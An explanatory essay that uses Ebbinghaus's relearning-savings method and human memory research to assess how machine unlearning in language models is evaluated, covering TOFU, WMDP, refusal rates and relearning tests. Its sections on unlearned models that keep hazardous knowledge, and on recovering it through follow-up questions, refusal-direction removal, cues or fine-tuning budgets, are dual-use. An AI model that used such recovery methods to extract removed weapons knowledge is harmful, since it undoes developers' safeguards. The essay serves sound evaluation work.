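# Relearning savings as a test of whether neural networks truly forget

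## How memory researchers measure forgetting, and what machine unlearning tries to do

Machine unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained neural network. The developer of a language model may want to remove a person's private data, a copyrighted book, or technical knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The usual check is to question the model afterwards, but this is a weak test because a model can keep information that it does not produce when asked.

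Likewise, someone who cannot recite a poem learned at school may have lost it, or may still remember it but be unable to recall it. Since the 1880s, psychologists have been able to look for memories that recall tests miss by timing how long the person takes to learn the poem again. If relearning takes less work than the first learning did, some of the memory has probably survived. Psychologists call the share of learning effort spared *savings*. A researcher can run the same test on a network by training it again on the material it supposedly forgot and measuring how fast the knowledge returns. The question here is whether this gives better evidence of removal than the model's failure to produce the material. The human research comes first because psychologists have had well over a century to find the method's faults.

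### The savings method

In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported experiments with himself as the only subject. He memorised rows of nonsense syllables so that nothing he already knew would help him. A test of forgetting usually used eight rows of 13 syllables each. He read each row until he could recite it twice without a mistake, waited a set time, and then relearned it to the same standard. He ran 163 of these tests in 1879 and 1880, with seven different waits ranging from about 20 minutes to 31 days.

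Savings is then a simple fraction:

savings = (original effort − relearning effort) / original effort

Effort can be measured in seconds of study or number of readings. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, give the example of a list that takes 25 readings to learn at first and 20 to relearn a day later, which saves 5 of the 25 readings, or 20%. Savings are zero if relearning takes as much effort as learning the list the first time, and 100% if the list needs no relearning.

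Ebbinghaus worked in seconds, with one refinement. His times included the final recitations, about 85 seconds for eight rows, and he took those out of the original time because reciting is not learning. (They cancel out of the difference on the top line.) In one test with the shortest wait he needed 1,156 seconds to learn the rows and 467 to relearn them:

(1,156 − 467) / (1,156 − 85) = 689 / 1,071 = 64.3%

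The table shows his averages beside those of three people who later repeated the experiment. Mack and Seitz took part in a German replication, and Joeri Dros spent about 70 hours learning and relearning lists for the later one in 2015.

| Wait before relearning | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2% | 54.4% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| 1 hour | 44.2% | 43.2% | 32.5% | 37.3% |
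| 9 hours | 35.8% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 day | 33.7% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| 2 days | 27.8% | 36.5% | 28.6% | 23.0% |
| 6 days | 25.4% | 30.9% | 20.5% | 16.8% |
| 31 days | 21.1% | 25.8% | 20.1% | 4.1% |

Savings drop steeply in the first hours and then hardly move. Ebbinghaus found that a short formula fitted his seven averages. With *t* for the minutes since learning and *b* for savings in percent,

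b = 184 / ((log t)^1.25 + 1.84)

which gives 30.4% for one day, against the 33.7% he measured. He offered it as shorthand for his own results and no more. He also thought that the last remnant of a learned row would take an indefinitely long time to vanish.

The odd figure in the table is Dros's 4.1% after a month. His figures there come from counting readings. Measured in seconds, his savings after 31 days were 9.0%, more than twice as high. Two of his ten lists took longer to relearn than to learn, which makes their savings negative. Dros also became slower over the weeks, by 2.67 seconds per list per day, perhaps from fatigue or because earlier lists interfered with later ones. A slower learner needs more time for any list, and the formula counts that extra time as forgetting. When Murre and Dros corrected for this drift, the 4.1% rose to 13.7%, still well below the other three. Ebbinghaus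 had a milder form of this problem. He learned more slowly later in the day, so he scaled down some of his relearning times to compensate. Savings measure memory only if the learner is otherwise equally good at learning both times.

What exactly does the fraction measure? Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, answer with a short derivation. Suppose that memory strength grows in proportion to study time, at a rate *v*. Learning a list to the chosen standard takes a time *L*, so the standard corresponds to a strength of *vL*. After a wait *t*, a fraction *f(t)* of that strength is left. Relearning has to make up the difference, so the relearning time *L_t* must satisfy

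vL = vL·f(t) + vL_t

Dividing by *vL* and rearranging gives (L − L_t)/L = f(t). Unlike recall scores, savings therefore equal the fraction of strength that remains, whatever standard the experimenter set.

All of this assumes that memory strength grows linearly with study, which holds up well for moderate practice. In another experiment, Ebbinghaus read rows of 16 syllables a fixed number of times and learned them fully the next day. Rows he had never read took 1,270 seconds to learn, rows he had read 32 times took 863, and rows he had read 64 times took 454. A linear model that uses only his separately measured one-day savings and reading speed predicts about 840 seconds for the rows read 32 times. The assumption fails with much heavier practice, where each further reading saves less work the next day.

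Psychologists largely gave up the savings method in the twentieth century, for reasons that Murre and Chessa list. People get better at learning nonsense syllables in general, and unless they practise beforehand, this improvement can be mistaken for memory of a particular list. Scores are unreliable when the standard is perfect recitation, though a lower standard, such as half the items correct, makes them more reliable. If learning does not progress at a constant rate, a saving of 40% does not represent twice as much memory as a saving of 20%.

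Savings is also uninformative when the material is very easy. Murre and Dros imagine a learner who masters any row in one reading and forgets it within ten minutes. They describe this as perfect savings, but their own formula gives zero, because relearning takes one reading, just as learning did. Either way, the score doesn't measure memory, because the first learning already took the minimum of one reading.

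### Traces that recall and recognition miss

A recognition test, which shows a person the answer among alternatives, usually detects more memory than a recall test does. In 1978, the American psychologist Thomas Nelson found that recognition was not more sensitive than savings, contrary to what psychologists had long believed. He used a procedure he had devised in 1971.

*A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) describes a way to measure savings. People learn pairs made of a number and a noun, and are tested later to find which pairs they have forgotten. The experimenter keeps some of the forgotten pairs intact and shuffles the numbers and nouns of the others into new pairs. People then study all of these pairs. Every number and noun is familiar from the first session, so the intact and shuffled pairs differ only in the link between number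 and noun. If people learn the intact pairs better, they have kept some memory of the old link. Nelson found this advantage even for pairs that people had failed both to recall and to recognise.

His design had a bias, however. People had learned the pairs by practising recall, so they had practised for the recall test after relearning but not for the recognition test. Groninger and Groninger reversed this. Their 35 students learned 20 pairs by picking the right noun out of five, and came back two, three or four weeks later. They tried twice to recall each noun from its number, and then tried to match all 20 numbers with all 20 nouns on a sheet. They then saw each pair once more, either intact or shuffled, and took a last round of tests.

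Of the pairs they had neither recalled nor recognised, students now recalled 38.3% of the intact ones and 25.3% of the shuffled ones within eight seconds. With no time limit, the gap narrowed to 38.3% against 31.3%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. On a final recognition test, they recognised 46.0% of the intact pairs and 33.7% of the shuffled ones. The advantage was much larger for pairs that students had recognised but not recalled, at 60.0% against 27.3% within eight seconds. Stronger traces of a memory therefore seem to make relearning faster, though this last comparison rests on only 84 pairs.

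These percentages measure performance after everyone has had the same single round of study, whereas Ebbinghaus measured the effort needed to reach a fixed standard. A 13-point gap is therefore not savings in his sense and can't be converted into a share of effort saved. The design does have a better control, because it compares old material with new material that the same person learns on the same day.

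It is less clear why people relearn the intact pairs faster. Groninger and Groninger consider two mechanisms. A memory trace too weak for recall or recognition may need only a little strengthening to become usable again. Or seeing the pair may bring back a forgotten link between its two parts. For example, a student who once connected 49 with MONEY by thinking of the gold rush of 1849 may not remember that link when shown the number alone, but may remember it at once when shown the number and noun together. In the second account, relearning works partly as a retrieval cue, a prompt that helps bring back stored information.

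In *The Six R's of Remembering*, Colin MacLeod reviews his 1988 experiments, which extended Nelson's finding from words to line drawings and photographs. People again showed savings for items they had failed to recognise, but only when the test after relearning was recall rather than recognition. This conflicts with the recognition gap that Groninger and Groninger found, and it means that an experimenter can miss savings by choosing the wrong final test. MacLeod thought at the time that relearning might act on retrieval as well as storage.

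In an earlier experiment of his, people learned numbers paired with French or English words, such as 27 with *maison*, and forgot many of the pairs over some weeks. They relearned the forgotten pairs equally well whether the word appeared in the original language or in translation, as *house*. Apparently they had retained the meaning but not the particular word.

The effect can also last for decades. In *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2022) report on Richard Atkinson, a psychologist who had learned sequences of words for his dissertation. Sixty-seven years later, he relearned the same words, some in the original order and some scrambled. He did considerably better with the original order, though he was not aware that the words came from his dissertation. This is a single case, but the scrambled lists are a good control because they contain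 the same words.

### Available and accessible

If relearning can detect memories that recall tests miss, then "forgotten" covers two different conditions. The standard terms for them come from Tulving and Pearlstone's *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (1966). Information is *available* if it is still in storage, and *accessible* if a person can retrieve it under the conditions of a given test.

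Their experiment used 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. The students heard a list once, with the words grouped under category names, such as "crimes" followed by *treason* and *theft*. Lists had 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four words to a category, and students knew they had to remember only the words, not the category names. Then half the students in each class got a blank numbered sheet, and half got a sheet with the category names printed on it. Students who heard the same list had been treated the same way until then, so any difference in recall has to come from the sheet.

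The category names helped with every list, most of all the longest. On the list of 48 words from 48 categories, students given the names recalled an average of 19.8 more words than students without them (roughly 35 against 15 or 16), a gain of 126%. When the other students were given the names on a second test, their recall also rose on all but one of the lists. Students who had the names from the start gained almost nothing from a second test (21.20 words against 21.17), so the extra attempt did not cause the other students' improvement.

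Some of the students' correct answers might have been guesses, since a person given "crimes" could write *theft* without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this against norms that record how often people name each word when given its category. The average probability for the words on their lists was between 5.2% and 7.8%. Even at 7.8%, one blind guess in each of 48 categories would produce fewer than four correct words, far short of 19.8. They also made a stricter check on a list where the cues had helped much less. On that list, students given category names wrote down 3.1 more words than the others. Guessing would account for about 0.16 more correct words, but the actual difference was 1.7.

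The cues helped students recall words from categories they would otherwise have missed entirely, but did not help them recall more words from each category they reached. Once students had remembered at least one word from a category, they recalled 2.32 words from it on average, with or without the printed names. A different sort of cue might have helped them recall still more, so cued recall gives only a minimum estimate of what is available in memory.

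### Interference, and whether anything is really lost

A common cause of failed recall is *interference*, in which one learned association makes it harder to learn or recall a competing one. In *proactive* interference, older learning disrupts newer learning, as when an office changes its door code and people keep typing the old one for a week. In *retroactive* interference, newer learning disrupts older learning, as when someone is asked for the old code a year later and can remember only the new one.

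Ebbinghaus saw that relearning could also measure how new learning interferes with old. A person learns a row of syllables, learns the same syllables in new combinations, and then relearns the original row. The extra work needed to relearn it measures the interference, but doesn't show whether the new combinations damaged the old associations or only block access to them.

Psychologists have argued for as long as they have studied memory over whether forgotten material is lost or only hard to retrieve. Ebbinghaus described three views: old impressions lie intact beneath newer ones, they fade, or they break up into pieces. In the 1960s, the two main theories of real loss were that the trace decays with time and that later items push it out of storage. *Spontaneous remembering after recall failure* (1974) gives evidence for retrieval failure instead. People tried repeatedly to recall a list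 of 20 words and never heard a word again once they had recalled it. Their recall kept improving, and most of the words they missed on one attempt came back on a later one, so those lapses were failures of retrieval. But they had already recalled all these words at least once, and the result may not hold for a list that someone has not thought about for a month.

The dispute is hard to settle because repeated failures to recall a memory do not show that it is gone. A cue that nobody has tried might still bring it back, which would show that it had been stored all along. Tulving and Pearlstone's results show that much of what people fail to recall is still in storage, but leave open the possibility that some of it decays or gets overwritten. Falling savings do not settle the question either. Ebbinghaus's drop from 58% to 21% looks like gradual loss, but it shows only that relearning took more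 work, which might also happen if the memory were intact but harder to reach. It seems safest to say that a good deal of human forgetting is failed retrieval, and that nobody knows how much of the rest is loss.

### What unlearning tries to do

A neural network stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. At each *training step*, a program runs a small batch of examples through the network, computes the *loss*, a measure of how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Fine-tuning* is further training after the main training, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples.

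An administrator can remove a record from a database by deleting its row. In a trained network, each training example changes many weights, later examples change the same weights again, and usually nobody can identify the weights that hold a particular fact.

An unlearning task starts with a *forget set*, the data or facts that the developer wants to remove, and a *retain set*, which contains what the model should keep. An *unlearned model* is the model after someone has applied an unlearning method to it, whether or not the method worked. The natural standard for success is a *retain-only model*, a reference model trained in the same way but never on the forget set. Psychologists have no counterpart to it because they cannot compare a person with an otherwise identical one who never studied the material. Nelson used shuffled pairs to work around this.

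One could meet that standard by retraining from scratch on the retain set alone. This is practical for a small network. For a large language model, it would mean paying for another full training run at every deletion request, so developers start from the trained model and try to get close to the retain-only model in relatively few steps.

Most of the methods they use belong to four families:

- *Raising the loss on the forget set* runs ordinary training backwards, so that each step makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, and without a restraint it soon damages everything else the model can do.
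- *Preference-style objectives*, such as negative preference optimization (NPO), treat the forget-set answers as bad responses and make them less likely than they were under the original model, with a push that weakens as the answers become rare.
- *Scrambling internal representations*, as in representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the intermediate values that the network computes, driving them towards a random direction on text about the unwanted subject and holding them near their old values on other text.
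- *Training the model to say it does not know* is fine-tuning on the forget-set questions with "I don't know" or a similar reply as the desired answer.

The last of these trains the model to decline questions on the forgotten subject, and the *refusal rate* is the share of those questions that it declines.

Researchers throughout the field use two benchmarks from 2024, TOFU and WMDP. TOFU, by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A developer fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to make it forget some. Because the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else, and making a retain-only model takes only a second, short round of fine-tuning that leaves out the authors to be forgotten. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, comes from Nathaniel Li and colleagues, who introduced RMU in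 the same paper. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. A successful method should lower a model's score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, while preserving its general abilities. Models pick up this knowledge from scattered text during their main training, so making a retain-only model would require finding all of that text and repeating the training without it.

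## Why a refusal rate cannot show removal, and what could

A refusal rate is easy to measure with a short program. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) put about 1,200 questions from WMDP's biology section to a range of unlearned models. Their program flagged replies that contained phrases like "I don't know" and "unable to answer" or words like "sorry" and "unclear", and replies that began with "No". Checked against a language model's judgement of 4,000 replies, the program flagged 90.6% of the refusals and 2.3% of the other replies, and 87.6% of the replies it flagged were refusals. A measured refusal rate of 1% or 2% may therefore consist entirely of false positives.

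A better program could fix those errors, but a perfect count of refusals would still be a poor guide to what a model knows.

### Errors in both directions

The table shows some of Gu and colleagues' results for one model with about 8 billion weights, which they call Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another. IDK+AP trains the model to say it does not know. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. SimNPO is a variant of NPO. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

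| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.09% | 5.92% |
| IDK+AP | 70.70% | 15.01% |
| NPO | 27.65% | 0.21% |
| GradDiff | 27.81% | 0.21% |
| SimNPO | 28.44% | 0.00% |

Ranking these methods by refusal rate would put IDK+AP first, though it lowered the model's accuracy by less than half a point. The model also stood by only 35.46% of its refusals when asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" It therefore declined about 5.3% of questions twice, compared with 5.6% for the original model, so a single follow-up question undid the whole effect of the refusal training.

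The other three models almost never refused, yet they scored close to chance. Their answers were often false or garbled. When Gu and colleagues asked about Vioxx, a painkiller its maker withdrew over heart risks, a model unlearned with RMU gave a made-up description of the drug, and one unlearned with NPO repeated meaningless tokens (words or pieces of words).

Low accuracy does not prove removal either, because a badly damaged model may score at chance whatever knowledge it retains. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, the NPO model fell from 63.82% to 50.58% and the GradDiff model to 46.15%. The SimNPO model followed simple instructions in 0.8% of cases.

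Even when a model answers "I don't know", it may be choosing that option because of its position. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, and the NPO model chose it 71.01% of the time. When they replaced the words with "I like the weather in California" and left the option in the same place, the model chose it 71.12% of the time. In a further experiment, they shuffled the order of the options, and NPO's rate for "I don't know" fell to 19.24%, close to the 20% expected from random choice among five.

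Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, found hidden knowledge in models that handle both images and text. They tried to remove facts about invented people from these models. One version of their method trained the model to refuse but left out the step that suppresses the answer. A grader gave its replies 4.90 out of 5 for not revealing the facts. When the same model had to choose among four options, it picked the right one 50% of the time, compared with 61.67% for the original model. Another approach triggers refusals by adjusting the model's internal values, and a model treated this way still picked the right option 45.83% of the time once it could no longer refuse.

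In some unlearned models, refusal may have little to do with why they no longer answer correctly. In many language models, a single direction in the activations controls whether the model declines a harmful request, and removing that direction makes the model comply. A 2026 experiment tested for this mechanism in six Llama-3-8B models, each unlearned on WMDP's biology material by a different method, and found a clean version in only one. Removing the direction ended that model's refusals but did not raise its biology score. In each of the other five, the removal worked only partly, the model rarely refused to begin with, or the output was too garbled to measure.

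That one clean result suggests that refusal and poor biology answers had separate causes in that model. It doesn't show that the knowledge was gone, because a different intervention on the same model restored part of its score. A single model gives little basis for concluding more.

### What refusal rates are good for

Refusal rates are useful for checking whether a model will reveal information in regular use, when nobody is trying to extract it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, match each kind of test to the threat it addresses, and they pair direct questioning with this one. Many developers need to know about this threat, and they can measure a refusal rate in an afternoon without access to the weights, whereas a relearning test requires fine-tuning the model repeatedly with different settings.

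Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for something much stricter than withholding an answer, but they agree that withholding is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs. A refusal is also better for an ordinary user than the likely alternatives, since someone who asks about a withdrawn painkiller is safer with "I don't know" than with a confident, made-up answer.

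Ordinary users rephrase their questions, so a single round of questioning overstates how reliably a model refuses. Gu and colleagues developed a method that applies RMU and then pushes the model's representations towards the state associated with refusing. The resulting model declined 63.98% of questions at first, but only 25.49% by the fifth round of follow-ups. A developer also needs to count how often the model gives the forgotten answer, because a model that produces gibberish never refuses but doesn't reveal the answer either. If the developer releases the weights, they also need to plan for people who can modify the model.

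### Three standards of removal

To claim more than good manners, a developer has to define removal. Three rival standards are in use:

- *Matching*: the unlearned model behaves like a retain-only model.
- *No information*: the weights carry no information about the answer.
- *No recovery within a budget*: nobody can get the knowledge back with a stated amount of data and compute.

Yoon and colleagues defend the matching standard. Training involves random choices, so training twice on the same data gives two different models, and the comparison has to be between the whole range of models that each procedure might produce:

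distance(models after unlearning, retain-only models) ≤ τ

Here τ is the difference the developer will tolerate, and the distance can be between weights or between outputs. Refusal does badly by this standard because a retain-only model need not refuse questions about the forget set. It may guess, make something up, or give a partly correct answer from general knowledge, so a model that refuses every time is easy to tell apart from it.

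Matching suits requests to delete particular data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and must later remove them. If the model refuses to solve those problems but is still better at mathematics because it trained on the solutions, the developer has not undone the training.

The standard allows a model to keep the answer if the retain set also contains it. This is right for a copyright claim, since the model could have learned the fact from a permitted source, but it does not address concerns about weapons.

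Comparing only outputs has a more serious weakness. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the ability to remove. They also trained a retain-only model on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages were almost identical to the retain-only model's, which is as close a match as an unlearning method could be expected to achieve.

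They next gave both models 500 steps of training on Korean. The bilingual model relearned it much faster than the retain-only model learned it. A third network, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the retain-only model. All three had behaved almost identically before this training, so the bilingual model must have kept something in its weights that its outputs did not show. The result was the same when the ability to be removed was multiplication and division. A fair test of whether models match therefore has to include how they respond to further training.

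Deeb and Roger define removal by what is in the weights. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. Suppose the true year had been 1949, and all the training text had given that year instead. Training would have produced slightly different weights. If unlearning then removes the fact completely, that difference should disappear, and the final weights should vary only by the chance that enters any training run. In symbols,

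I(U(θ), Y) = 0

*Y* is the answer, treated as if it could have been either year. *θ* stands for the weights after training, which depend on *Y*, and *U* is the unlearning method. *I* is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

If the two years are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is one bit. Someone who could always work out the year from the unlearned weights would gain the whole bit, and someone who did no better than a coin toss would gain nothing. A person who was right 80% of the time, whichever year was true, would gain

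1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

so the method would have failed, even though the weights no longer settle the matter.

By this definition, a consistently wrong answer is also information. A model that always ranks the correct option last scores 0%, but anyone who knows this can pick the option it ranks last and be right every time. Chen and colleagues checked their full method for this fault because its first choice was correct only 15.83% of the time, well below chance. When they always picked the option at the same rank, the best rank they found was correct 30% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

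The formula applies only to facts that nobody could guess. General knowledge can rule out that the World Health Organization was founded a million years ago, but it can't determine whether the year was 1948 or 1949. The formula also fits isolated facts much better than skills such as programming. Nobody can calculate it from a single trained model, because it depends on what the weights would have been if the answer had been different.

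The standard is also very demanding. Even a trace that no one could ever use would count as failure, and Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach. A network with every weight set to zero would pass, so a developer must also check what other knowledge the model has kept.

The budget standard replaces "no information" with a criterion developers can test. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the attacker the unlearned weights and part of the forget set, and allows at most 400 examples and 150 training steps. These limits depend on a judgement about who the attacker is, and a model that passes at 150 steps may still fail at 1,500. But a budget can also be too large to test unlearning, because with enough data an attacker can teach the subject to a model that never knew it.

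A budget should also state the permitted means of access. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) propose three levels of testing. The first uses the original questions, the second uses the same questions in other forms, such as paraphrases and translations, and the third uses deliberate attacks, including relearning. A refusal rate on the original questions belongs to the first and lowest level.

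### What relearning, cues and interference bear on

Relearning speed tests the budget standard most directly, because it measures how much training recovery takes. It also tests matching when compared with the relearning speed of a retain-only model, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment. It is weaker evidence about the no-information standard, because a model might relearn quickly if it is still familiar with the subject or the style of question, even if the particular facts are gone.

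An experimenter could avoid this problem by adapting Nelson's shuffled pairs, training one copy of the unlearned model on true answers (such as 1948) and another on equally plausible false ones (such as 1949). If the copy trained on true answers learns faster, on average over many facts, the weights probably still held some information about those answers before retraining.

Retrieval cues can test removal more directly. If a cue that does not contain the answer brings back facts nobody could guess, more often than chance allows, the weights must have held those facts. The model then fails the no-information standard and any budget that allows the cue, even with no training steps. To test matching, the experimenter would give the same cue to a retain-only model.

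Suppose an unlearned model takes longer than a retain-only model to learn that the organization dates from 1949. The old answer may be interfering, which would be evidence that the model fails both the matching and no-information standards. It would be little evidence about the budget standard, because a trace can interfere with new learning even if no one can retrieve it.

### Finding savings and finding none

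Suppose an unlearned model relearns the forget set in 40 steps, while a suitable comparison model that never saw the material needs 100. The most likely explanation for the 60 steps saved is that the unlearned model retained something it first learned. Deeb and Roger object to relearning time as a measure because, without a reliable baseline, nobody can tell from the step count alone whether the information was hidden or removed.

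Now suppose both models need 100 steps. This result shows only that the test detected no surviving knowledge. The weights may still hold the knowledge in a form that the chosen examples, learning rate or number of steps did not bring out. A single successful method can show that knowledge survived, but proving removal would require ruling out every method, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

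Researchers who use quite different tests accept that passing them does not prove removal. Lizzo and Heck write that evaluation of this kind "cannot certify deletion". Deeb and Roger retrain a model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others, and they warn that this could miss facts hidden separately in different parts of the network. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, estimate how much information a model's internal values still carry about which texts were in the forget set. Their method gives a lower bound, so a high estimate is a warning, but the true amount could be large even when the estimate is low.

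A negative result is still evidence of removal, but its strength depends on the test's record. If a test detects hidden knowledge in nine out of ten models known to contain it, and never raises a false alarm, then finding nothing multiplies the odds of removal over hiding by ten. A test that detects it in only one model out of ten barely changes the odds. These figures apply only to models like those the test was tried on. Some developers deliberately make their models slow to fine-tune, which can eliminate relearning savings even though the knowledge is still there.

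## Measuring how fast a model relearns

### The first savings test on a network

In the late 1980s, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on one set of sums and then on another, and found that it could no longer solve most of the first set. They called this *catastrophic interference* (researchers now usually say *catastrophic forgetting*) and considered it a serious problem for anyone using such networks to model human memory. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) responded in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* by applying Ebbinghaus's method to a neural network, which nobody had done before.

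Researchers trained a network for 40 epochs (passes through all the training examples) on 16 additions involving 1, such as 1 + 3. They then trained it for 40 epochs on additions involving 2. Within five of those epochs, it could solve fewer than 3 of the original 16 problems. They then trained it on the 1s again, mixed with additions involving 3, which were new to it. If it had lost the 1s completely, it should have learned them no faster than the 3s.

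Accuracy on the 1s rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three epochs and to 97.5% after five. But the network did about as well on the 3s over those five epochs, so the quick recovery alone was not evidence of memory. The network did clearly better on the 1s only over a longer period of 25 epochs. Hetherington and Seidenberg also trained new networks on both sets from the start and found no difference between them, which rules out the 3s simply being harder. They concluded that the original network had kept some information about the 1s.

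Researchers adopted savings as a measure of forgetting in networks, and *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, from 1993, describes a group who all used it.

### Running the test

A relearning test on an unlearned model follows the same plan, with more to settle in advance:

1. Choose the examples for relearning and the questions for testing. The questions should differ in wording from the examples, or the model may score well by repeating a sentence it has just seen.
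2. Choose the *optimiser*, which is the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights, and the *learning rate*, which sets how large those changes are.
3. Set a budget, meaning the largest number of training steps that any model will get.
4. Copy the weights of the unlearned model and of the comparison model, and train both copies in exactly the same way. Many optimisers keep running averages of earlier steps, so each copy needs a newly started optimiser.
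5. Test each copy before the first step and then at set intervals.
6. Compute a score from the results, and repeat the whole test with the examples in a different random order.

The experimenter should make these choices, including which score to use, before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to find a setting that gives the preferred answer.

Frequent testing takes a lot of computation, so experimenters often estimate what happened between tests. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language, switched them to another until they had lost the first, and then retrained them on the lost language. They tested every 100 steps and drew a straight line between neighbouring results to estimate when a model reached the target. By the same method, a model that scores 70% at step 16 and 80% at step 24 is estimated to reach 75%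 at step 20. Their models relearned the lost language 14% faster than models that had never heard it learned it, a difference that less frequent testing could easily have obscured.

### Steps to a threshold

The simplest score is the number of steps a model needs to reach a chosen accuracy. If *A(t)* is its accuracy on the forget set after *t* steps of relearning, and *c* is the threshold, then

T = the smallest t for which A(t) ≥ c

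Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, applied this measure to unlearning and called it *relearn time*. They counted epochs until the loss, rather than the accuracy, reached a fixed level. In one experiment, they tried to remove one person from a network that recognised ten celebrities' faces. Raising the loss on that person's pictures produced 100% error on them and 18.4% error on a general test, the same error rates as in a network retrained without the pictures. The unlearning was perfect by the usual measures, but networks treated with this method relearned what they had supposedly forgotten very quickly. Golatkar and colleagues' own methods, which add noise to the weights, gave relearn times closer to those of a retrained network.

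The count needs a baseline, as Deeb and Roger objected. Ebbinghaus used his own first learning, but that figure rarely exists for a large language model. It met each fact at scattered points in a long training run, among a great many other things, and nobody counted the steps it needed to learn that one fact. It has also become a much better learner since. A retain-only model is just as experienced and lacks only the forget set, so its learning time makes a fairer denominator:

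S = (T_reference − T_unlearned) / T_reference

The *anamnesis index* (from the Greek for recollection) compares the same two times as a ratio, T_unlearned / T_reference. Each time is measured until the model's accuracy on the forget set comes within a chosen margin of α percent of the original model's accuracy. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), an index near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and one far below 1 suggests that some information remains. If S is computed with the same threshold, the index equals 1 − S.

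In an invented example, an experimenter trains three models on a set of four-choice questions and tests them every eight steps. The reference model has never seen the material before, while models A and B were each treated with a different unlearning method.

| Step | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| 8 | 31% | 52% | 51% |
| 16 | 40% | 70% | 67% |
| 24 | 51% | 80% | 80% |
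| 32 | 67% | 87% | 87% |
| 40 | 80% | 90% | 92% |
| 48 | 87% | 93% | 95% |
| 56 | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| 64 | 95% | 96% | 98% |

With a threshold of 80%, the reference needs 40 steps and model A needs 24:

S = (40 − 24) / 40 = 40%

The anamnesis index is 24/40, or 0.6. Savings for the same two models vary with the threshold the experimenter chooses. If we count only the steps at which tests took place, the reference reaches a 50% threshold at step 24 and model A reaches it at step 8, so savings are 67%. At a 95% threshold, the times are 64 and 56 steps, and savings fall to 12.5%.

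Murre and Chessa's derivation for human memory had no such problem, because the standard cancelled out. A person who first learns a list to a higher standard also has more of it left after a given wait. In an unlearned model, whatever remains is fixed before the test begins. Suppose that strength grows by *v* with each step, that the unlearned model starts with a leftover strength *m*, and that the threshold corresponds to a strength *c*. The reference then needs *c/v* steps and the unlearned model (*c − m*)/*v*, so

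S = m / c

and a higher threshold always gives a smaller percentage. Model B fits this pattern. Its leftover is worth 16 steps of training, which is 67% of 24 steps, 40% of 40 and 25% of 64.

It is therefore best to fix one threshold in advance, and to publish the whole curve and the raw step counts as well. Someone who wants to know whether an attacker could recover the knowledge within 30 steps can't tell from the 40% savings alone and needs the raw count of 24 steps.

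A threshold score can also end the count too early if a model passes one test by luck. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) guarded against this in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* by requiring a running accuracy of 90% for five steps in a row. If the learning rate is so high that both models pass the threshold by the first test, the measured savings are zero, however much the unlearned model has kept.

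### A higher start or faster learning

Models A and B both have savings of 40% at the 80% accuracy threshold, but for different reasons. Model A starts at 25% accuracy, the level of guessing, as the reference does, and then learns faster. Model B starts at 40% accuracy, which the reference reaches at step 16, and follows the reference's curve from there. Both model B and the reference take 24 steps to go from 40% to 80%, so model B has no savings when measured from the same starting accuracy.

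Model B may well have kept something, since it answers 40% of the questions correctly before any retraining, but an ordinary test would have shown that without relearning. The relearning test is meant for cases like Model A, which scores the same before retraining as a model that never saw the material. S alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a report of S should include the starting accuracy. When the starting accuracies differ, an experimenter can also begin the count for both models at the same accuracy, as in the comparison above.

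Another approach is to measure how much a model improves over the first few steps. With *n* early tests at steps *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the average gain is

G = [(A(u₁) − A(0)) + … + (A(uₙ) − A(0))] / n

The experimenter then subtracts the reference model's gain from the unlearned model's. This score needs no threshold and very little training. The training also stops before the models reach the top of the scale, where their results would all be similar.

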